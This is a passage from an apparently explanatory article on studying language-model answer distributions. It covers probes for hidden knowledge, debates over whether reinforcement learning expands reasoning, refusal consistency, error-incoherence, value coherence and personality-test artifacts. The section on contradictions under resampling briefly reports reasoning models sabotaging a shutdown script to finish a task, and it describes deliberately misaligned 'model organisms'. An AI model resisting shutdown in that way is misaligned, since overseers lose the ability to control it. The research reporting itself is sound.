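$K$ is much like an AUROC calculated within a single question. If $K$ is 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one, and the model counts as fully knowing the fact.

The result depends on the score. *External* scores use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of the answer's string, the same probability with length normalisation, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. *Internal* scores can use any of the network's intermediate computations. For their internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has *hidden knowledge* if $K$ is higher with an internal score than with any external one.

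The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. These asked who someone's spouse was, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. Such questions have one right answer that is hard to guess. The researchers left out questions about capitals because those are easier to guess. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model marked them all against the answer key. On 64% of questions, no answer matched the exact wording of the reference answer, so the researchers added that wording to the candidates by hand.

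One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. That B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same model name. The table shows three of Gemma 2 9B's scores.

| Candidate | Right? | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
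| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, the model counts as fully knowing who makes the bus, even though it would answer "BMW" about three times in four. The example also shows how little the definition requires. The probe scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group", and all six scores are below one half, so the probe would reject every candidate if it were used as a plain classifier.

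For all three models and all four kinds of question, $K$ was higher with the probe than with any external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score throughout, so these models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. On about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate. The figure was 7.2% of all questions when the answer's string also had to have a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a random ranking against 100 different wrong answers would put the right one first about 1% of the time.

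A finding of "never in 1,000 samples" applies only to the conditions of the test. Each question was worded only one way, and the prompt asked for only the answer, so the model could not reason first. Some of the missing answers might appear if the question were worded differently or the model could reason before answering.

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each way of choosing an answer gets the question right.

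| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of the samples at random | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Highest string probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, after adding the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Any right answer among the samples counts | 44.3% |

The last row is in effect pass@1,000, and its accuracy is twice that of a majority vote. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of those answers, since the probe can't pick them out either. The 32.0% can't be achieved in practice, because adding the right answer requires knowing it.

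### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

The probe was trained on labelled answers to 2,000 other questions, while the external scores involved no training, so some of the knowledge might come from the probe. The probe can't have memorised the facts, because the researchers removed test questions from the training set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no person asked about in one set was an answer in the other. A linear probe has only one weight for each number in the hidden state, a few thousand in all, and halving the training data made little difference.

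The probe could have learned shortcuts, though. A big record label can be the right answer to both a training question and a test question, but the gap also appeared for spouses, where this wouldn't help. Style is harder to rule out. The right answers in training all matched the reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which produces odd text. A probe could learn to prefer names written the way the dataset writes them, and the reference answers added by hand are written that way. Style alone wouldn't put "Volvo Buses" above a clean wrong answer like "BMW", but it could inflate the 9%. One could test this by also adding another question's reference answer, which would have the right style but be wrong.

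The comparison also covers only three external scores, while the definition requires beating every external score. Recalibrating any one of the three would not change its $K$, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers. But a classifier trained on all three might narrow the gap.

Another objection is that hidden states may mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found this, and also found that a model can produce false answers based on such associations through nearly the same internal process as true ones. If the question were who a singer married, a probe that detected only association would rank the singer's husband above a stranger, but perhaps not above the singer's brother.

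*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its mistakes better than another model's do. They had no advantage over whole datasets, but they had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed. Much of what a probe picks up may therefore be general information about the question, with a smaller part specific to the model. The study predicted whether an answer would be right but did not rank candidate answers, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden knowledge.

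Researchers can also test for stored knowledge without training a probe, which lets them study closed models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests whether a model has stored a fact by prompting it to reproduce the fact in its original context, then checks whether the model can answer questions about the fact. The paper concludes that recall is the main bottleneck. This fits the idea of hidden knowledge, although the original context may also make the fact easier to guess.

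### What reinforcement learning adds

Many reasoning models learn through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. This usually raises average accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that the base model couldn't.

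Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used maths, programming and visual problems to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries.

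An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, a US maths competition for high-school students, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model was also fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training changes the probabilities of solutions the base model could already write. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k at every $k$ they plotted.

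The sampling settings may account for part of the loss. They included a top-p of 0.95, which removes every alternative to a token whose probability is above 95%. Training makes such tokens more common, so some solutions may still be in the model but have become impossible to sample with these settings.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. They counted a try as a success only if its reasoning was also valid. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The advantage was less clear on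 two easier sets of problems, and there was none on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution, reported strict and lenient versions of the result, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The judge model could still have been harsher on a base model's untidy solutions than on a trained model's. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read solutions to the hardest problems themselves. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, and for five of the six from AIME 2024 that they could judge. Guessing therefore explains some, but not all, of the base models' success on AIME.

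### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@k can also hide new abilities. Raising the success rate on a problem from zero to 1% lifts its pass@256 from zero to 92%, while raising it from 12.5% (one in eight) to 100% adds almost nothing. But most of ordinary training goes to problems the model already solves at least once in eight tries, which makes correct answers it can already give more likely without adding new ones.

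Over 20 passes through its training problems, a maths model with 7 billion parameters became able to solve some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

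Some problems may appear newly solved only by chance. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, it has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and it would then probably succeed at least once in the next 256 tries without any training. A second experiment is more convincing. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then built a method that concentrates on such problems and gives less weight to rewarding right answers. The table shows pass@256 after ordinary training with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, and after training with their method.

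| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new method also raised single-try accuracy on all four. The table is better evidence that training can avoid losing solutions than that it finds new ones, because the only large gain over the base model is on AIME, where the ten-point gain is three problems out of 30.

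*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training can't learn from problems the model never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reward. It proposes a curriculum to solve this. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that penalising wrong attempts can help even on these problems, perhaps because it moves probability to solutions the model hadn't tried.

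The two positions are closer than they look. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. On a 40-step problem, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 7,500 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries rises from about 3% to nearly 100%, even though it could already do every step some of the time.

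Three other papers from 2026 give mixed evidence. In *What Broke & Why*, training Qwen3-14B raised accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which would match a drop from 20 problems solved to 19 on a 30-problem test. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* finds that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end, though they may have been present from the start but too weak to detect.

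### Agents that take many steps

Resampling can't replace steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up who the director is. Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore limited both the number of tries and the number of searches per try in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 tries and up to five searches per try, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81.

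Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion, but the numbers are too small to settle it. After training, the model could solve five new problems and could no longer solve one that it had solved before. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. A model trained to copy expert solutions to the same training questions solved only 73, and there were nine questions that only the reinforcement-trained model could solve, compared with one that only the imitation-trained model could.

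Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that on four kinds of task, trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew. The advantage shrank or reversed when the agents had few turns. The trained agents' single actions were no better than the base models' on average. From the same starting point, the trained model chose the better action in 47% of cases on a programming task and 43% in a grid game. Right after a deliberate error, those figures were 67% and 66%. The training seems to have taught the agents to recover from mistakes, a skill they have less chance to show on one-answer maths problems.

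### Where the dispute stands

For maths problems with a single final answer, the evidence supports much of what Yue and colleagues said. Ordinary training mostly makes the model more likely to give right answers that the base model could already produce, and it loses some rare ones. The stronger claim, that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model can do, looks doubtful given the results on unsolved problems and on agents.

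Part of the disagreement is about what "can't solve" means. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so without truncation every model would eventually write every solution. "Can't solve" therefore means "didn't solve within a given number of tries", and a new ability is a probability that has risen from negligible to useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model stopped solving during training, as well as its final score. That would be more informative than a single pass@k curve, where gains and losses cancel.

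The main experiments used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, often with only a few thousand training problems. They don't show how much the strongest current models have gained from longer training on far more varied tasks, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models without access to their base versions.

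## What the distribution shows about stable dispositions

The question "I've had four beers but feel fine, so I can drive home, right?" tests whether a model tends to be cautious, rather than whether it knows a fact such as the name of a capital city. Such a tendency is a *disposition*, as are values, political stances and habits such as refusing dangerous requests. To say a model has a disposition is to predict how it will respond next time, so the tendency has to persist when someone repeats the question, rewords it or changes the settings. One answer can't support that prediction, because a model that is cautious half the time can give the same cautious reply as one that always is.

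### Two models with the same score

If each prompt gets only one answer, averaging over many prompts doesn't show how consistently a model answers each one. Suppose two models respond to ten prompts, each of which allows a cautious or a careless answer. Model A always gives the cautious answer on seven prompts and never on the other three. Model B gives it 70% of the time on every prompt. With one answer per prompt, both models have an expected score of seven cautious answers out of ten.

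Repeated sampling tells them apart. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a cautious answer on prompt $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over all $n$ prompts. If a cautious answer counts as 1 and a careless one as 0, the variance of a single answer to a random prompt is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The sum of squares measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and the other sum measures the randomness within each prompt. The total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models, but it comes entirely from differences between prompts for A and entirely from randomness within prompts for B.

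A user who gives model B the same prompt five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one careless answer, whatever the prompt. Repeating a prompt to model A doesn't change whether the answer is careless, but a developer can list the three prompts that get careless answers and look for what they have in common.

With few answers per prompt, B looks more like A than it really is. If each prompt gets five answers, B's observed shares will differ between prompts by chance, and about a fifth of the variance will seem to lie between prompts. Multiplying the within-prompt variance by $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of answers per prompt, corrects this.

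### Unwanted behaviour as a rate

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently models refuse by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. So these models behave like A on most requests and somewhat like B on the rest. The unstable requests were concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label covered an average of 99% of responses to each request about self-harm, but only 57% for requests involving copyrighted text.

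The fraction of requests whose label changes depends on the number of samples. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time and otherwise refuses, the label will change in 33% of sets of 20 samples but only 10% of sets of five. Labelling errors also raise the fraction. With a different judge, Llama 3.1 8B's figure rose from 27% to 32%.

Larsen also reports that a single response from this model matches the most common of its 20 labels 92.5% of the time. For safety, the most common label may be the wrong thing to measure. Given one request 20 times, the model refused ten times, answered partially seven times and answered fully three times, so the most common label was "refusal" even though the model fully complied 15% of the time.

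Other benchmarks report rates from the start. *AuAu* (2026) measures how often models give authoritarian-leaning responses, and repeats each questionnaire item and scenario ten times. Reversing the order of the answer options moved the average score by only 0.03. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measures how often models give in when a user pushes back, and the rate depends heavily on what counts as giving in. In one comparison, Qwen 3 32B gave in at least partly 68% of the time but fully only 11% of the time. Results on whether a model kept its position also agreed only moderately across three wordings of the same case.

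### Consistent and erratic failures

The difference between A and B also matters for forecasts of AI risk. An AI system that steadily pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that fails erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates as models become more capable. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error on each into two parts:

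$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the fraction of the error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions $i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

At 0, the model repeats the same errors every time. At 1, every error is a departure from its average behaviour.

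They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or actions. Such questions are also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the responses to each question at their median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

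The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as these transformers grew, but bias fell much faster. Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged, but averaging is often impossible when an AI system acts in the world and can't undo its steps.

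Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the training objectives for their tasks had no serious flaws, so their experiments provide little evidence about models trained towards the wrong objective. They concede that in such models, bias from the objective could come to dominate as other errors shrink. Many worries about misaligned AI concern models of this kind.

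### Eight right answers in nine

A later study, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), disputes the measure. It considers a model that picks the right option eight times in nine, yet has an error-incoherence of 1.000, the highest possible score.

This happens because the main version of the measure averages the logarithms of probabilities. Each sampled answer counts as a probability of 1 for the chosen option and $10^{-12}$ for the others. Averaging the logarithms over nine answers gives the right option a value of 0.046 and the wrong option that appeared once a value of about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. After rescaling, the right option has nearly all the probability, so the average answer is right, the bias is zero, and the single mistake counts entirely as variance. The table shows four invented cases that Graham and colleagues scored with the original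 code.

| Nine answers to a question with three options | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, the rest split three to two between the wrong options | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

Hägele and colleagues also tried a version based on squared errors and found the same patterns. That version has a milder form of the same problem. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability $p$, the squared bias is $2(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is

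$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{2(1-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)} = p$$

On such a question, the measure is the model's accuracy, so a model that is right eight times in nine scores 0.89. The same holds for each unit test in the coding task. If the cautious answer is right in the earlier example, model A scores 0 and model B scores 0.7.

Error-incoherence tends to rise with accuracy, so it can make larger models look more erratic than they are. Graham and colleagues re-measured three open model families with four other statistics: the entropy of the answers, how often two answers disagree, how often an answer differs from the most common one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, while error-incoherence rose in two of the three.

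Both results can be true at once. Suppose that out of 100 answers from a small model, 40 are wrong and 20 differ from its most common answer, while for a large model the figures are 10 and 8. Error-incoherence is roughly the second figure divided by the first, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though the large model departs from its most common answer less than half as often. The measure is reasonable for describing what kind of errors remain, but it is a poor guide to how erratic a model is. The finding about reasoning length holds up better, because accuracy was lower on questions that took longer, and lower accuracy would tend to push the measure down.

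### Contradictions under resampling

Graham and colleagues also object to treating all variation as incoherence, because a coherent model may give different answers when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference. They cite an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The sabotage, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

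They therefore wrote 175 short questions, including the one about driving after four beers. Each has one clear reading, and either the stakes are high or one answer is clearly better. Each model answered every question 20 times with room to reason, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers so that no single speaker could sincerely give answers from two different groups. They measured incoherence as the entropy over these groups. A model that refuses every time, or always replies that it has no preference, scores zero.

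Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats of entropy per question, or 1.06 effective positions. All 20 answers were compatible with each other on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

The study also tested "model organisms", versions of GPT-4.1 that were deliberately given flaws through extra training on a narrow set of examples so that researchers could study misalignment. One was trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. It averaged 0.89 nats, or 2.4 effective positions, and its 20 answers to "Who are you?" gave five incompatible identities. Another was trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?", although earlier work described it as adopting a Hitler persona.

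Researchers usually describe these models by how often they give misaligned responses. That rate doesn't show whether a model has a stable bad goal or switches between incompatible positions. Some of the contradictions may also come from general damage to the model. The insecure-code model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 94% to 78%, though the Hitler model's did not. For models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought coherence back to normal.

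In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 questions in three framings each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They split the entropy of the answer groups into variation within each framing and variation due to the framing, much as the variance of models A and B can be split into variation within and between prompts. Where answers varied noticeably, the variation within a framing was several times as large as the variation due to the framing. Small samples tend to inflate the second part, so the true contribution of framing is probably even smaller.

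The design makes it hard for a model to look incoherent. The judge is told that full consistency is common and that it should not invent contradictions, and developers train models to give particular answers to many of the questions. Graham and colleagues accept that a low score does not prove a model coherent. A sample of twenty answers would also have an 82% chance of missing a position that the model takes in 1% of its answers.

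### Stated values

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They reported that the choices fit a consistent ranking, more closely in larger models. But a forced choice can't reveal indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the result did not hold when a model could also choose a neutral option. According to Graham and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison.

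Another test is whether a model's choices stay consistent when one of the options improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They paired each version with 30 other statements, ten times in each order. A model that prefers the better versions should choose them at least as often as the worse ones. Across 16 model configurations, the win rate stayed level or rose at every step through the seven versions in only 60% of cases. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

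Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time. Reasoning raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

The test is strict, since losing a single extra choice out of 20 is enough to fail. A steadily changing curve fitted the win rates well, which suggests that many of the violations were small. But the test is also lenient, because a win rate that never changes passes. If a model always picked the first statement listed, every version would win ten times out of 20 and the model would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its win rates were notably flat, so it may have passed partly by not responding to the improvements.

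Values can also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. When a model ranked 15 countries on a trait in two of these contexts, its choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons. When models chose between outcomes, the broad order of their preferences stayed the same, but their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

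These changes were systematic. All five models' choices shifted towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when they had no task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons and Llama 3.1 8B's in 15, although a shift of the same size is easier to detect in a model whose choices are less random.

A preference that depends on context can still be stable. If a model reliably ranks a country higher in video scripts than in news articles, that pattern is a disposition. But a test without a task shows only part of it.

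### Political stances and personality scores

On political tests, a model's individual answers are often less stable than its overall position. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewording a political statement could reverse a model's verdict on it. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), where models voted on real parliamentary motions, rewording the prompt sometimes changed smaller models' votes but not their general ideological positions. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), larger models were generally more stable than small ones when the answer options changed order, but not when the wording changed.

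Random changes cancel out over many questions, but an error that pushes every answer in the same direction does not, and it can look like a trait.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how this happens with personality tests. A test of neuroticism, the tendency to worry, contains statements such as "I worry about things" and reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". They model respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

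$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is a general bias toward high or low numbers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones. Half the difference between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of statement therefore reflects the trait, and half their sum reflects the bias.

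Suppose a model answers every statement with a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its average answers to regular and reversed statements are the same, so its estimated trait is neutral. Its estimated bias is +1 because 4 is one point above the midpoint. On a test with no reversed statements, it would get a high neuroticism score every time.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality test with 300 statements. People who agree more with the worried statements tend to agree less with the calm ones (a correlation of −0.82), but models that agreed more with the worried statements tended to agree more with the calm ones too (+0.68). Across the five traits tested, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still biased.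 These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't rule out a trait that all models share. But the models' estimated traits clustered near the neutral midpoint.

Repeating a test can't reveal this kind of bias, because the bias repeats too. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that personality scores hardly varied over five trials under neutral conditions, but changed when the prompt described a location or an event. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), however, found that scores varied widely when the test was repeated. Different settings may explain part of this conflict, since *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that temperature 0 by itself makes results almost perfectly repeatable.

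Changing the format of a question can show whether a model's answers are stable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that when the order of the answer options was reversed, Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent answers to only 28% of the items on a racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 19% on a sexism test. Changing the punctuation at the end of the question had much less effect.

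### What a split could mean

Suppose a model has to choose between a cautious plan and a bold one, and picks the cautious plan in 70 of 100 fresh conversations. At least four explanations fit this result, and they predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | What further tests would show |
|---|---|
| Weak preference | The share rises steadily as the cautious plan improves, and many answers become "no preference" when the model may say so |
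| Mixture of characters | Answers to otherwise unrelated questions in the same conversation go together |
| Sensitivity to wording | The share is near 0% or 100% for any one wording, but differs between wordings |
| Noise | The share stays the same across wordings, hardly responds to better plans, and predicts nothing else in the conversation |

The effect of wording, including the order of the options, is the easiest to isolate. A model that picks the cautious plan in ten of 20 trials may have picked it every time the plan was listed first and never when it was listed second, or five times in each order. In the first case the order alone decides the answer, which can happen when a model has no preference between the plans. In the second, the order has no effect. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses greedy decoding on several rewordings of a prompt, so nearly all the remaining variation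 comes from the wording. But greedy decoding can't measure the strength of a preference, because a model will give the same answer every time whether it favours an option by 51% to 49% or by 99% to 1%.

The idea of a mixture of characters comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). They describe a chatbot as an improviser that could continue a conversation as any of many characters, with each new line ruling some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have chosen one. If the player gives up, asks for the object, then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

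A similar test could work for dispositions. Suppose a model is asked two questions in the same conversation and gives the cautious answer to each 70% of the time. If the answers are independent, both will be cautious in 49% of conversations and both careless in 9%. If the model instead plays a cautious character in 70% of conversations and a careless one in the rest, the figures will be 70% and 30%, with no mixed pairs. Both questions should test caution but be on unrelated topics, such as investments and hiking, since a model might otherwise repeat its earlier reasoning. The experimenter could also write the first answer for the model. If the second answer follows the inserted one just as closely, the text of the conversation produces the link, and the model need not have had a character beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues would expect that result, since on their account the conversation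 narrows down the possible characters.

The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave each model a description of a patient and had it fill in a questionnaire as that patient 50 times. For five of six models, the scores typically varied by only 2% to 4% of their average, as we would expect if the description left only one character to play. But the explanation also requires the same model to vary more without a description, and the wide spread in that condition came from differences between models. The insecure-code model's five identities look more like a mixture, but Graham and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, so nobody knows whether the identity in one answer would predict the identity in the next.

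Telling a weak preference from noise requires choices of varying difficulty. Suppose a model chooses option $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U(u)}$, where $U$ is how much it values the option and $\alpha$ is how reliably it acts on that value. A 70–30 split between two options means that $\alpha$ times the difference in value is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A small difference with reliable choices fits that split as well as a large difference with unreliable choices.

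In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this kind to choices about politeness. In one scenario, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the language model picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". From the counts at each number of stars, Murthy and colleagues estimated how much weight the choices gave to being informative, to being kind, and to showing the listener a certain balance of the two. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, which pure noise would not easily explain. On choices not used in the fitting, the mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Beating random weights is an easy test, and a mixture of a blunt character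 and a kind one might pass it too.

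## Comparing one distribution with another

Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the prompt in the Australia example. The shares of Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth move from 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The model now names a wrong city more often than the right one, but its entropy rises only from 1.09 to 1.17 nats. To see how much the answers changed, the developer has to compare the two distributions directly. The same comparison works when the second distribution comes from another source, such as a fair coin or a survey of real people.

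### Two measures of distance

The *total variation distance* between distributions $p$ and $q$ is half the sum of the differences in their shares:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Canberra loses 0.3 and Sydney gains 0.3, so the distance is 0.30, which means 30% of the probability has moved to a different answer. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The distance also limits how well anyone can tell the two prompts apart. Here, someone who knows both distributions and sees one answer can correctly guess which prompt produced it at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

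The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their midpoint, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Here the midpoint is 0.45, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.1. Melbourne and Perth contribute nothing because their shares stayed the same. The first sum is 0.088 bits and the second is 0.082, so the divergence is about 0.085 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. This is how much information one answer gives, on average, about which of two equally likely prompts produced it.

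### Telling a change from chance

Two samples from an unchanged model also differ. If the original shares are the true probabilities, two sets of ten answers have an average total variation distance of 0.26. With 100 answers in each set, the average is 0.08. A distance of 0.30 between two sets of ten is therefore weak evidence that the new prompt changed the distribution.

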